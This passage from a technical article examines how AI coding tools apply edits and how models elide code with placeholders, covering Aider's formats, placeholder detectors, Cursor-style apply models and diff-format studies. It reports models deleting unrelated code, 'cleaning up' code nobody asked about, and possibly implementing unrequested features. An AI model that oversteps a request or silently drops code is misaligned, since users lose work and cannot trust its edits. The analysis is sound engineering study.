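        return round(subtotal + tax, 2)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

The earlier attempts fail because the file has nine lines of code where the quotation has dots. Aider then cuts each side into two pieces. The first two lines occur once in the file, and Aider replaces them with an identical copy. The return statement also occurs once, and Aider replaces it with the rounded version. The nine lines in between stay in place because no piece contains them.

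The dots therefore divide one edit into several smaller ones and don't match any code themselves. This is safer than treating them as a wildcard. If "..." under SEARCH could match any code, a model could delete those nine lines by leaving the dots out of the replacement. Aider rejects that block because the search and replacement text don't have the same number of dots. The drawback is that a model can't delete a long method by giving only its first and last lines with dots between them, even when the deletion is intentional.

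Suppose that `estimate()`, a method higher up in the class, also ends with `return subtotal + tax`. The return statement then occurs twice and the block fails, although a person would know which one to edit. A wildcard search starting at `def total(self):` would find the right line, but Aider doesn't require the pieces to be near each other or even in the same order as in the file.

That can also send an edit to the wrong method. If the last line of `total()` is `return subtotal + tax  # includes VAT` and the model omits the comment, the only exact match for the second piece is in `estimate()`. Aider would round the estimate instead of the total and report success.

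There is one exception to the rule that a piece must match. If the old piece is empty and the new one is not, Aider adds the new piece to the end of the file. This happens when the SEARCH text stops at the dots and the REPLACE text continues after them:

```
cart.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    def total(self):
        ...
=======
    def total(self):
        ...
        return round(subtotal + tax, 2)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
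```

The new return statement ends up on the last line of `cart.py`. If the file ends with a method, the indentation makes the statement part of that method, so the file still loads.

### When three dots are real code

OpenOxide warns that this procedure breaks in languages where "..." is valid code, and lists Python's `...`, the spread operator in TypeScript and ranges in Rust. The danger is small in TypeScript and Rust, because a spread such as `...items` has a name directly after the dots and a range normally has values around it, so neither would usually be alone on a line. The danger is greater in Python, where a line with only `...` is common.

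Even there, the order of attempts prevents most accidents. Suppose `cart.py` has an empty method for other programmers to fill in, and the user now wants it to save the cart:

```
cart.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
    def on_checkout(self):
        ...
=======
    def on_checkout(self):
        self.save("last_order.json")
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

If the quotation is correct, the exact match succeeds and Aider never interprets the dots. If the model has misquoted the `def` line, the exact match fails and Aider tries to process the dots, then rejects the edit because they appear on only one side. This failure is safe, though the reason for it has little to do with the misquoted line.

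The harmful case is the reverse, with correct old text and dots only in the new text. Take the shipping example again and replace the comment with a bare `...`:

```
cart.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
        if subtotal < 50:
            subtotal += self.shipping
        tax = subtotal * 0.20
        return subtotal + tax
=======
        ...
        tax = subtotal * 0.20
        return round(subtotal + tax, 2)
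>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Aider's rule about unpaired dots doesn't reject this block, because Aider applies the rule only after an exact match fails, and here the match succeeds. Aider writes the dots into the file, Python evaluates them with no effect, and small orders ship for free. In TypeScript, a bare `...` would be a syntax error that any parser would catch. The rule misses dots inside a comment in every language, since Aider counts only dots that are alone on a line.

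### Rules in the prompt

The copy of Aider's prompts on elifuzz contains a rule against elision for each format, but the rules do more to prevent elision in the old text than in the new. The search/replace prompt requires every SEARCH section to match the file character for character, including comments. It describes the replacement only as the lines to put into the source code and doesn't require them to be complete.

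The unified diff prompt includes a warning that a patch with missing lines won't apply correctly. This is true for removed lines and context, at least before flexible patching, but it is misleading for added lines, because a hunk that lacks half of the new method still applies.

An optional passage in Aider's prompt calls the model diligent and tireless and adds, "You NEVER leave comments describing code without implementing it!" This is aimed mainly at stubs, but a model that takes it literally could also do too much. For example, `cart.py` has a comment about supporting gift cards one day, and the model might implement that feature while changing the code to round the total. To prevent this, Aider has another optional passage that tells the model to do what the user asks "but no more".

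Rules can also conflict when two models share the work, as in Aider's architect mode. The planning model's prompt includes the instruction "DO NOT show the entire updated function/file/etc!" The second model then must write complete code from an abbreviated description. This may explain why nearly all the lazy comments in Aider's polyglot results came from such pairs.

A rule in a prompt can't guarantee anything, since the model may ignore it and no program checks whether it did.

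### Detectors for placeholder comments

koda_core has a detector that checks each edit for new placeholders before the tool asks the user to approve the change. If the detector finds one, it sends the model an error message with an instruction to write the actual code.

Apart from a comment mark and parentheses, the line may contain nothing but one of the detector's 14 phrases and the dots after it. Applying that rule to a few possible lines gives these results:

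| Line in the new text | What the detector does |
|---|---|
| `# rest of code ...` | Rejects the edit |
| `// ... existing code ...` | Lets it through, because the line begins with dots |
| `/* rest of code ... */` | Lets it through, because text follows the dots |
| `# rest of code …` | Lets it through, because the ellipsis is a single character |
| `# same body as before` | Lets it through, because there are no dots |
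| `...` | Lets it through, because there is no phrase |
| `Existing code ...` | Rejects the edit, even if the line is ordinary text |

The detector would also miss the comment that made the shop lose its shipping charges. It would miss repeated placeholders too, because it only checks whether a placeholder is new. If an earlier edit has already left `# rest of code ...` in the old passage, the model can write the same comment three more times without being flagged.

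False positives are rarer but easy to construct, because the detector doesn't require a comment mark. The shop's discount-code page might label a text field "Existing code ...", with the label on a line of its own. If the user asked for that label, the detector would reject the edit and return a message telling the model to stop abbreviating.

A longer list of phrases would catch more placeholders but also raise more false alarms. A detector that rejected every new comment with dots in it would have stopped the shipping edit, but it would also reject `# wait for the payment ...`, which a programmer might well write.

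A larger gap is that the validation code applies the detector to edits but not to the tool's Write command, which can replace a whole file. Before an overwrite, the code checks that the path is allowed, that there is some content, and that the model has explicitly requested an overwrite. The 15-line version of `cart.py` would pass, whatever its comment said. Version 0.3.0 of koda-core still lists the placeholder check for edits only.

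### Length checks

A length check works best on whole-file writes. Roo Code, a coding assistant that runs inside an editor, improved its detection of incomplete file writes in version 2.2.21 by taking the file's predicted length into account. The release notes don't include a threshold or the source of the prediction.

Suppose such a tool is set to expect 300 lines and raises an alarm if the file is more than 10% shorter. It would catch the 15-line `cart.py`, whatever the programming language or the comment's wording, but it would miss the missing body of `shipping_zone()`, which leaves 283 lines. The shipping edit shortens the file by only one line, so no practical threshold would catch it.

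Unlike the length of the old file, a good prediction of the new file's length allows for requested deletions, such as the removal of four obsolete methods. A poor prediction causes a false alarm, for instance when the model predicts 300 lines and then writes a tidier version in 250. If the model makes the prediction itself, the predicted length may be too short because it already allows for code the model will leave out.

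The length of a replacement inside a hunk is weak evidence of elision. Good edits often replace many lines with fewer, and a program can't tell a simplification from an omission without knowing what the user asked for. The user does know, so it helps if the tool shows clearly what an edit removes. *editblock* compares the old and new passages line by line and displays only the differences, because otherwise every repeated line would look as if the model had removed it and added it back. For the shipping edit, the user would see two lines about shipping replaced by a comment, which is hard to overlook when the request was about rounding. But this works only if somebody reads the diff, and koda_core can approve some changes automatically.

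## Keeping the placeholder and merging it into the file

A coding tool can request placeholder comments instead of rejecting them, and have a second model restore the omitted code. The main model writes only the code that changes, with a marker such as "// ... existing code ..." wherever it skips unchanged code. The second model, called an apply model, is usually smaller and faster. It reads the edit together with the original file and writes the complete new file.

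Borgnia's *Instant Apply with Relace* presents this as a way of using the model's laziness to advantage. (Relace sells an apply model.) The main model answers in the style it already prefers. It doesn't have to quote old code exactly, so one wrong space can't make the edit fail. The expensive model writes only a few lines, and a cheaper one copies the rest. The marker is no longer a mistake, because the tool defines it for both models. Stubs remain a problem, since the file contains no code to replace them.

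### From six lines to 300

For the request to round the total in `cart.py`, the process would go like this:

1. The tool sends the main model the file and the request, with an instruction to mark every stretch of code that it skips.
2. The main model returns six lines:

```python
# ... existing code ...
    def total(self):
        # ... existing code ...
        tax = subtotal * 0.20
        return round(subtotal + tax, 2)
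# ... existing code ...
```

3. The tool passes these lines to the apply model, along with the original file. In Cursor's version of 2024, the apply model also received the conversation with the user.
4. The apply model writes out all 300 lines. It replaces the outer markers with the code above and below `total()`, and the inner one with the docstring and the first eight lines of the calculation.
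5. The tool compares the new file with the old one and shows the user the difference.

The conversation matters because the same abbreviated edit can stand for different new files, and a model that has read the request can select the intended one, while a fixed rule cannot. Apply models from Morph, another company that sells them, can take a summary instead of the conversation. Morph's *Fast Apply* recommends that the main model add a short first-person description, such as "I will add async/await error handling".

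Strict use of the markers also reduces the ambiguity. *Cursor Composer System Prompt*, a published copy of the instructions for an editing feature in Cursor, requires a marker for every unchanged region and includes a warning that "a less intelligent language model" will read the edit. Under this convention, the main model can delete `remove_item()` by showing the methods before and after it with no marker in between. But if the model forgets a marker, the edit looks like a request for deletion.

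Programmers have tried to do the merge with ordinary code. An early version of Copilot in Visual Studio, Microsoft's editor, used string matching and pattern recognition to work out where an edit belonged. According to Microsoft's *Smarter AI Edits in Visual Studio Copilot* (2025), this succeeded only about 50% of the time. Borgnia gives the example of a user who wants to rename the function `userLogin` to `customerLogin` and add a check to it. The abbreviated edit contains only the new name, so a simple merging program finds no match in the file, adds `customerLogin` as a new function and leaves `userLogin` in place.

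Microsoft therefore switched to a model that writes an "ideal" version of the whole file. A program then compares that version with the real file to find the edits. This is slower than the old method, which ran almost instantly on the user's computer, because a model has to generate text.

### Using the old file as a guess

The obvious weakness of an apply model is that it is slow. To change one line of `cart.py`, it has to produce about 3,000 tokens, and a language model normally generates tokens one at a time, with a full pass through its calculations for each.

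Speculative decoding shortens the wait by guessing upcoming tokens. If a method that needs little compute proposes the next 50 tokens, the model can check them all in a single pass by calculating what it would have written at each position. The program keeps the guess up to the first token that differs from the model's, puts the model's token there, and makes a new guess. The final text is the same as it would be without guessing.

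Usually a smaller model makes the guesses, but an apply model has something better, since most of the new file is identical to the old one. Cursor calls its version of the technique speculative edits. The old file itself serves as the guess:

1. The program proposes the first 50 tokens of the old `cart.py`. The model agrees with all of them, and the program proposes the next 50.
2. This continues until the guess contains `return subtotal + tax`. The model accepts `return`, then wants `round(` instead of `subtotal`, so the program discards the rest of the guess.
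3. The model writes the new expression.
4. The program finds its place in the old file again, for instance by searching for the text after the changed line, and goes on proposing tokens from there.

With guesses of 50 tokens, the file would take 60 passes, plus a few more around the change, instead of 3,000. The real gain is smaller, partly because the model must first read its prompt. Cursor measured about 1,000 tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter model, about 13 times as fast as the same kind of model without speculation. At that speed, `cart.py` takes 3 seconds instead of about 40. Cursor did not publish the full algorithm.

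The speed depends on how much of the file stays the same. If the user asks for 100 new lines, the old file contains no useful guess for them. Speculation also doesn't prevent elision. If the apply model would have written "rest of the class unchanged" after `total()`, it rejects the guess and writes the comment instead.

### Cursor's test of 2024

Cursor wanted an apply model because the best general models were slow at large edits and made mistakes even in small ones. In one example, a coding agent (a model that works through a task step by step) attempted a simple edit seven times and gave up because of a recurring syntax error.

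To compare models, Cursor collected about 450 edits of files with fewer than 400 lines and had each model write the complete new file. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, graded the results. Cursor chose it because, on a few dozen examples, its grades matched the company's own more closely than GPT-4 Turbo's or GPT-4o's did.

The Claude models did best. Cursor admits that a Claude grader probably favours text written by Claude models, though it says the scores matched its own impressions. Besides leaving code out, GPT-4 deleted commented-out code and blank lines, and "cleaned up" code unrelated to the request.

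Cursor then trained its own apply models, starting from openly available models in the Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder families. It had few real examples of merges, but many requests in which a user had selected some code and typed an instruction. For each request, GPT-4 wrote a chat answer and a language model merged the answer into the file. Cursor combined these synthetic examples with examples based on the real merges, in a ratio of 80 to 20. It also reduced the number of examples in which the file was very short or nothing changed.

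The best of the trained models, based on Llama 3, outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The grader's bias is less of a concern here because none of the three is a Claude model. It could still have affected the result if Claude wrote the merged files in the training data. Cursor doesn't say which model wrote them.

The test was also a poor guide to how useful the models were. All three of Cursor's trained models scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo, but when Cursor's staff used them, only the best one felt better, and the others were often less useful than GPT-4.

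### Cursor's case against diffs

A diff would have avoided most of the copying. Cursor decided against using one because most models wrote inaccurate diffs, and it suggested three possible reasons for the inaccuracy.

One argument against diffs is that a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a shorter answer gives it less calculation in which to find the correct solution. But in Cursor's own design, the main model has already found the solution before the merge begins, and Cursor says that applying the change should be straightforward. A model that reasons at length before it edits has also done much of its calculation by then.

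Cursor also blamed line numbers, because models are bad at counting lines. If a line number such as 123 is a single token, the model must choose the correct line in one step, often at the start of its answer. This is a good argument against ordinary diffs, but not against Aider's, which have no line numbers. Cursor borrowed the idea of leaving them out from Aider for its test of diffs.

The remaining reason is that diffs are rare in training data compared with whole files, especially in post-training. Aider chose unified diffs because models have seen many of them. These claims can both be true, since diffs can be much rarer than whole files and still common enough to learn. The disagreement is about whether models have seen enough diffs to write them well. GPT-4 Turbo's 61% score with Aider's diffs and Cursor's test don't settle this, because the tasks were different and Aider's program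 tolerated many formatting errors.

Models generally write inaccurate diffs, but Claude 3 Opus was an exception. When it wrote its edits as diffs, it was faster and more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo rewriting whole files with speculative edits. Cursor's best trained model only "almost" matched it. Opus was grading its own work, which may have helped its score, but the comparison doesn't support the view that whole files are inherently more accurate. Cursor rejected Opus because it was still too slow, and because only Anthropic could have added speculative edits to it.

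Cursor has since changed its approach. In May 2025 a user in the forum thread *Claude 4 Sonnet & Opus now in Cursor* inferred that the new Claude models were replacing text in files directly, while other models still relied on the apply model. Heule and Katz write in *Continually improving our agent harness* that by spring 2026 Cursor gave each model the edit format it had been trained on: a patch format for OpenAI's models and string replacement for Anthropic's. They don't mention the apply model. Cursor now also has its own main model, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Cursor trained it with tools equivalent to those in the product. That model still uses speculative decoding, but extra layers of the model make the guesses.

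Heule and Katz report that a model given an unfamiliar format uses more reasoning tokens and makes more mistakes. This supports Cursor's old argument that familiarity matters, but that argument is no longer a reason to avoid diffs, because AI companies now train their models to write partial edits. Willison (2026) points out that this training may also make Claude models more likely to misuse the edit tools of other companies' products.

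### Apply models from other companies

Relace and Morph still sell the idea as a service, and both claim to have improved on Cursor's results. Borgnia reports that Relace runs at over 2,000 tokens per second with about 98% accuracy. Morph claims 98% accuracy at 10,500 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model. At those speeds, rewriting `cart.py` would take about 1.5 seconds with Relace and 0.3 with Morph.

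These figures come from the sellers, and nobody appears to have tested them independently. In Morph's own comparison, which it says covers more than 10,000 edits, its product scores 98%, search-and-replace with Claude 86%, Cursor's apply model 85% and Aider 80%.

Borgnia also claims that search/replace edits fail more than 10% of the time on average, and that the rate drops below 2% when the main model abbreviates and an apply model merges the edit. Even if both figures are correct, the failures may not be equally serious. A search/replace block that doesn't match leaves the file unchanged, whereas a bad merge can produce a file that looks complete but has lost a method. If each merge has an independent 2% chance of failing, a programmer who accepts 50 of them has a 64% chance of at least one bad merge.

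Borgnia also claims that diffs and search/replace blocks take 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as abbreviated edits. This is plausible for a rewritten method, because a search/replace block contains both the old and new versions. It isn't true of the rounding change, where the abbreviated edit and the search/replace block are both six lines long.

People who want to run an apply model themselves can use *FastApply-7B-v1.0*, which the developer Kortix made by training the open model Qwen2.5 Coder to merge edits. Kortix says it generates about 150 tokens per second, so merging an edit into `cart.py` would take 20 seconds. Kortix also promises high accuracy but gives no figure for it.

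Kortix's prompt for the model forbids "placeholders, ellipses" in the output. The rule is necessary because an apply model, like the chat models that left placeholders in the first place, has to return a whole file. Kortix's sample program also limits the prompt and answer to 8,192 tokens combined. The file appears in both, so at ten tokens per line, a file of more than about 400 lines would exceed the limit.

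### When the merge deletes code

Some Cursor users lost code in the way the apply model should have prevented. In the thread *[... rest of the file remains unchanged ...]*, about a version from December 2024, someone asked for a minor change to a 1,600-line file. Cursor cut the file to 300 lines and left the message in the thread's title in place of the missing code. Another user in the thread lost unchanged parts of a web component, including the line that made it available to other files. Users had complained of similar losses in *AI Started to be lazy, and diff is omitting code*, and someone replied with a promise to make the feature "more robust to exactly these sorts of situations".

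An apply model could cause this damage to `cart.py` by copying the last marker into the new file as if it were an ordinary comment, then stopping. The main model could also cause it, for example by omitting a marker or describing the change too vaguely. The users saw only the final file, so their reports don't show which model made the mistake, and they can't show how often it happened.

Long files seem to have been the main difficulty. After Cursor improved its apply model, a user replying to truell20 in *We shipped several upgrades to the Apply model* said it still sometimes removed unrelated code from files of more than about 1,000 lines. In the 2025 thread *Thoughts on the apply model*, one user found many functions missing after several rounds of edits, and another reported waits of more than five minutes for files of over 4,000 lines. Cursor's test included no files of more than 400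 lines, so it could not have revealed these problems.

The custom model may not have handled longer files. According to an old page of Cursor's documentation, the tool used it only for files under 400 lines and gave longer ones to GPT-4 Turbo. If that was still true when users lost code, Cursor was using the model best known for elision to write out long files, where elision was most likely.

Cursor had some safeguards. As of March 2025, according to *How Cursor (AI IDE) Works*, it ran each merged file through a linter, a program that checks code for likely mistakes. It then showed the main model the linter's results and the actual changes. If the merge had gone wrong, the main model could call a tool named "reapply", which had a smarter model redo it. A linter would probably flag the problem if the apply model deleted an import that the file still needed, but it would be less likely to flag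 a missing `remove_item()` if only other files called that method.

The same article advises keeping files under 500 lines and warns that instructions such as "stop deleting random code" are useless because they don't reach the apply model. It suggests asking the main model to provide the full file in its edit instead. That may well help, but the expensive model then has to copy all 300 lines again.

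### Restoring missing code without a second model

A program can also compare the old file with the new one and restore code that should not have disappeared. *MIGRATELIB* (Islam, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that includes this kind of repair and moves Python projects from one library to another. The paper extends the group's study of 314 library migrations and describes the missing code more precisely. All three models tested often skipped code that needed no migration, usually with a comment saying that the next block remained unchanged, which means that much of the missing code was due to placeholder elision and not only silent deletion.

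Islam and colleagues wrote a stricter prompt for the new tool, MigrateLib, asking for the entire code "even if only a part of it is changed". GPT-4o still skipped some of the code, especially parts that were repetitive or didn't use the old library.

MigrateLib runs the project's tests before and after the migration. If a test that used to pass now fails, it lists the differences between each old file and its new version. It treats a hunk as skipped code if it meets three conditions:

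- None of the removed lines uses the old library.
- More than 90% of the changed lines are removals.
- The hunk has at least nine lines.

It then restores the removed lines and reruns the tests. Islam and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying them on a set of example migrations.

Suppose the owner of the shop wants to replace `json`, the library with which `cart.py` saves and loads carts. The rules would have these effects:

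| What is missing from the new file | What MigrateLib does |
|---|---|
| `shipping_zone()`, 20 lines, with one comment in its place | Restores it |
| Nine lines in the middle of `total()`, with one comment in their place | Leaves them out, because removals are exactly 90% of the changed lines |
| The two lines that charge for shipping | Leaves them out, because the hunk is too short |
| All of `load()`, which uses `json` | Leaves it out, because it uses the old library |
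| A 15-line helper function that the new library really does make unnecessary | Restores it, though nobody needs it |

The rules don't depend on the wording of a comment, so the tool can also restore code that the model deleted without leaving a comment. In one real project, GPT-4o removed a function called `_get_project` from the middle of a file. Nothing else in the file used it, but the project's tests did. MigrateLib put it back, and the project's developers later wrote code that used it.

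Islam and colleagues evaluated the tool with GPT-4o on 717 migrations in 175 projects, all with tests that ran at least 80% of the code. With the model's edits alone, 193 migrations (27%) passed every test that had passed before the migration. Restoring skipped code raised this to 215 (30%). The median share of those tests that still passed rose from 65% to 80%.

MigrateLib found something to restore in 260 migrations, about half of those that had failed a test. The repair improved 88 of them, made no difference to 131 and made 41 worse. Where it made no difference, the migration usually had other faults that broke most of the tests. The harmful repairs often came from misplaced lines. When the model had changed the code on both sides of a gap, MigrateLib sometimes restored the missing lines in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error and made every test fail. MigrateLib already runs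 the tests after each repair, so it could avoid much of this harm by undoing any repair that makes the test results worse.

The same approach would be harder to use for other kinds of edits. In a migration, a program can recognise unrelated code by checking whether it uses the old library, but there is no equally simple check for a request to "simplify the cart". If the user asked to move `shipping_zone()` to another file, a tool with MigrateLib's rules might put the method back because the 20 missing lines have nothing to do with `json`.

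## What diff formats cost in accuracy and tokens

Diff formats require the main model to quote old code exactly, which it doesn't have to do with an apply model. Since 2025, several research groups have measured the resulting failed edits and token use. Their results mostly favour search/replace blocks over unified diffs, the opposite of what Aider found in 2023.

### Writing down a known change

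A model that edits a file has to work out what to change and also write the change in the right notation. Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025), in *Diff-XYZ*, tested only the notation. They collected 1,000 real changes to open-source files, 200 each in Python, JavaScript, Java, Kotlin and Rust. Every change consists of an old file, a new file and the diff between them. The model gets two of these and has to produce the third, which makes three tasks:

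- **Apply:** write the new file, given the old file and the diff.
- **Anti-apply:** write the old file, given the new file and the diff.
- **Diff generation:** write the diff, given both files.

Diff generation is the closest to what a coding tool needs, although it is easier because the model can see the finished file. A program applied each diff to the old file and checked whether the result matched the new one, ignoring blank lines. These are the shares that matched:

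| Model | Unified diff | Unified diff without line numbers | Search/replace blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 69% | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 83% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 30% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 17% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6% | 5% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 44% | 7% |

A fourth format replaced the plus and minus signs with the words ADD and DEL, which are harder to confuse with code. It did much worse, and GPT-4.1 scored only 8% with it.

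GPT-4o was about equally accurate at listing the lines to add and remove in the two main formats, unified diffs and search/replace blocks. On a scale where 1 means exactly the right set of lines, unified diffs scored 0.90 for added lines and 0.84 for removed lines, while search/replace blocks scored 0.91 and 0.83. But search/replace blocks produced the correct file far more often, so many of the unified diffs must have contained the right changes in a form that did not fit the file. In a separate run with a shorter prompt, 97% of GPT-4o's unified diffs were well formed, but only 58% applied successfully.

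Glukhov and colleagues suggest that search/replace blocks do better than unified diffs because each block stands alone and needs no line numbers or hunk lengths. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the program that applied the diffs ignored those numbers whenever it could place a hunk without them. Unified diffs probably also do worse because models miscopy context lines.

Leaving out the line numbers, as Aider does, made the GPT models perform worse and the Claude and Gemini models perform slightly better. Glukhov and colleagues think the numbers may help a model keep its hunks in order even when the program applying the diff doesn't use them. If so, writing line numbers could help a model even when the numbers are wrong.

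Training also affects accuracy. When the prompt did not describe the unified diff format, GPT-4.1 used OpenAI's own patch format in more than half of its answers and scored 34%. Adding a description raised its score to 76%.

Search/replace blocks beat unified diffs for every Qwen model except the smallest, which scored zero with both formats. Another small model, GPT-4.1 nano, could hardly use search/replace blocks. None of the models reasoned before answering, and each had only one attempt, so a coding tool that allows retries should get better results.

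### Training a model on each format

A prompted model may do well with a format only because it saw that format often in training. Cheng and colleagues reduced this advantage by fine-tuning a separate copy of the same model on each format, using the same set of about 59,000 Python edits. They then measured how often the edited code passed its tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the averages over five benchmarks were:

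| Edit format | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Whole file, no fine-tuning | 48.70% |
| Whole file | 57.07% |
| Unified diff with line numbers | 33.15% |
| Unified diff with line numbers, numbered input | 37.66% |
| Text-anchored diff, shortest unique anchor | 45.68% |
| Text-anchored diff, at least three lines of context | 54.43% |
| BlockDiff | 55.98% |
| FuncDiff | 57.32% |

Models fine-tuned to write diffs with line numbers did worse than the original model did when it wrote whole files. Replacing the line numbers with text anchors closed most of the gap, but only when the anchors were fairly long. Cheng and colleagues attribute the rest to fragmentation, meaning that a model trained on complete programs has to write pieces that start and stop at arbitrary lines.

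BlockDiff and FuncDiff avoid such fragments by rewriting complete units of code, and they merge changes that belong together. Suppose the user wants `total()` to calculate both the ordinary price and the sale price differently, and the sale price is in a branch inside the loop over the items. BlockDiff has the model rewrite the loop once, in five lines, instead of writing two fragments.

FuncDiff's lead of 0.25 points over whole files is too small to mean much. It led by 1 point with the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, but trailed by 1.4 points with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and by 2.3 in a JavaScript test. Function-level diffs therefore seem about as accurate as whole files on these tasks.

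But the code in these tasks was short enough that copying a whole file was easy. It averaged between 57 and 318 tokens, depending on the benchmark, while `cart.py` has about 3,000. On 80 tasks with more than 300 tokens of code, FuncDiff still did about as well as whole-file output (40.75% against 39.75%), while ordinary text-anchored diffs scored 33.75%.

Line numbers may work better when the model also has to quote the line. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. It receives numbered code and writes patches that each contain a line number, at least one old line to delete, and any new lines. To insert a line, it has to delete an existing line and write it again next to the new one. Repeating the line uses extra tokens, but in preliminary experiments it reduced the number of patches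 that were off by one line. The program that applied the numbered diffs of Cheng and colleagues used only the numbers, so quoted text could not help it place an edit. Microsoft does not compare its format with one that locates edits by quoted text alone, so it is unclear whether the numbers improve accuracy.

### When a whole file is cheaper

Search/replace blocks contain both the old and the new text, so a large enough edit makes them longer than the whole file. Suppose an edit rewrites a fraction *f* of a file that is *N* tokens long, using *k* blocks, and the new text is about as long as the old. Each block also needs *h* tokens of overhead for the file name, the markers and any unchanged lines in the anchor. The total cost is about

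```
2fN + hk
```

A whole file costs *N* tokens, so it is cheaper once

```
f > (N - hk) / 2N
```

Suppose an edit to `cart.py` needs 10 blocks. At ten tokens per line, each block uses 40 tokens for the file name and three markers, and another 20 for one unchanged line that appears in both halves. With *N* = 3,000, *k* = 10 and *h* = 60, the blocks use 6,000*f* + 600 tokens. They break even with rewriting the whole file at *f* = 0.4, or 120 of the 300 lines.

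Most edits are probably well below that. *Cascaded Code Editing* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that software updates change 15% of the code on average. If an edit changed 15% of `cart.py` in 10 blocks, it would take 1,500 tokens, half as many as the whole file. A single request to a coding tool may change much less than a software update does.

Small changes can take many tokens when they are scattered. Renaming a variable that appears in 50 separate places takes 50 blocks, and their overhead alone is 3,000 tokens, as many as the entire file. Diffs also save few tokens in short files. In a 30-line file, three blocks lower the break-even point to 20%, and with five blocks, writing out the whole file always takes fewer tokens.

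When an edit only adds code, the model quotes no old code except the anchor, so blocks use fewer tokens than the whole file whenever their overhead is less than the length of the old file. When an edit only deletes code, the break-even point is the same as for an edit that replaces code, because the model doesn't have to write a replacement but the whole file also gets shorter.

### Teaching a model to choose the shorter format

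Neither a diff nor the complete code is always shorter, so Cheng and colleagues trained models to choose between them, a method they call AdaEdit. For each training example, a program writes the change in both formats and keeps the version with fewer tokens as the answer to learn. Because the examples were short, the diff used fewer tokens in only 19% of cases with FuncDiff and 24% with BlockDiff.

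The trained model begins each answer with "diff" or "python", which commits it to a format, so it has to predict which version will be shorter before writing either. With BlockDiff, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the shorter version 91% of the time.

Prompting larger models to make the same choice worked badly. Given a description of BlockDiff and one example, GPT-5 chose correctly on only 57% of tasks. On 24%, its choice was more than 50% longer than the shorter option. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly on 25%, partly because it often reverted to standard unified diffs, which the program could not apply.

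The savings were moderate. On the 80 longer tasks, the results were:

| Format | Pass rate | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 39.75% | 648 |
| Text-anchored diff | 33.75% | 613 |
| Text-anchored diff with AdaEdit | 33.00% | 433 |
| BlockDiff with AdaEdit | 37.94% | 466 |
| FuncDiff | 40.75% | 547 |
| FuncDiff with AdaEdit | 40.69% | 482 |

Cheng and colleagues claim savings of over 30% on long code without a loss of accuracy. In this table, FuncDiff with AdaEdit saves 26%. Only the text-anchored version saves more than 30%, and it passes noticeably fewer tests. The savings should grow with longer files, where unchanged code makes up more of the answer.

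Generating fewer tokens also doesn't shorten the wait proportionally. In a controlled trial with Copilot users, Microsoft's patch model generated 59% fewer tokens per response than the system it replaced, but suggestions appeared only 7% sooner. The old system rewrote about eight lines around the cursor, not the whole file. It also used several models in sequence, and the new model can put several edits in one response, so the format accounts for only part of either difference.

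### The "context tax"

Wang and colleagues found almost no savings from partial formats when they ran two DeepSeek models on Aider's polyglot benchmark:

| Format | DeepSeek-V3, solved | DeepSeek-V3, tokens | DeepSeek-R1, solved | DeepSeek-R1, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 56.0% | 357,100 | 67.6% | 2.6 million |
| Search/replace blocks | 55.6% | 352,500 | 65.8% | 2.5 million |
| Unified diff | 52.4% | 381,200 | 64.0% | 2.8 million |

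Diff formats save tokens by leaving out the rest of the file, but by one account a "context tax" uses up those savings. The tax is the old code that a model has to quote so that the tool can place an edit.

Diff formats do carry a penalty, but this benchmark exaggerates it because its exercises are short and contain little unchanged code to leave out. The formula predicts that partial formats will save very little on such exercises. Most of DeepSeek-R1's tokens are reasoning, which obscures how many the edit itself uses. The result is weak evidence about small edits to longer files, such as rounding the total in a 300-line file.

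Wang and colleagues propose using an apply model to avoid the drawbacks of diff formats. In their test, DeepSeek-V3 wrote abbreviated edits and a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter apply model merged them into the files. DeepSeek-V3 generated 38% fewer tokens than when it wrote whole files. The total number of tokens rose by almost half because the apply model then wrote out the files, but its tokens are cheaper and faster to generate. The benchmark run took 17% less time and cost 19% less, while the share of exercises solved fell from 56.0% to 54.2%. With DeepSeek-R1 as the main model, the share rose from 67.6% to 75.1%.

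The apply models needed fine-tuning. On merges taken from real commits, the 7-billion-parameter model reproduced the correct file exactly in 26% of cases before fine-tuning and 65% after. In one example before fine-tuning, it damaged or dropped two functions while merging a change to two others.

### Ambiguous anchors and header overhead

The cost of a format depends partly on how well the model uses it. Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, removed the model from the comparison. A program took 97 edits with known results and wrote each of them correctly in several formats. Another program then applied them. This gives the average length of an answer from a model that makes no mistakes:

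| Type of edit | Whole file | Search/replace blocks | Unified diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose documents (31 edits) | 695 tokens | 45 | 67 |
| Python bug fixes (33) | 54 | 38 | 55 |
| JavaScript bug fixes (33) | 104 | 61 | 83 |
| All (97) | 274 | 48 | 68 |

Partial formats save many tokens on long documents with small changes. On the short Python functions, a unified diff uses slightly more tokens than the whole function because of its headers.

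Search/replace blocks were the shortest, but 11 of the 97 produced the wrong result. In each case the old text occurred more than once, and the program replaced the first match. Five of the 11 were in code. The unified diffs all worked because their line numbers identified the right place.

Both results make their format look better than it is. The figure of 48 tokens is too low for blocks that always work, because preventing the 11 wrong edits would have required longer anchors, which use more tokens. The unified diffs had perfect line numbers only because a program, not a language model, calculated them.

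Cheng and colleagues found that even after fine-tuning, text-anchored diffs often failed to apply because the model had quoted too little text to identify a unique location. BlockDiff and FuncDiff rarely had this problem, since a complete function seldom occurs twice.

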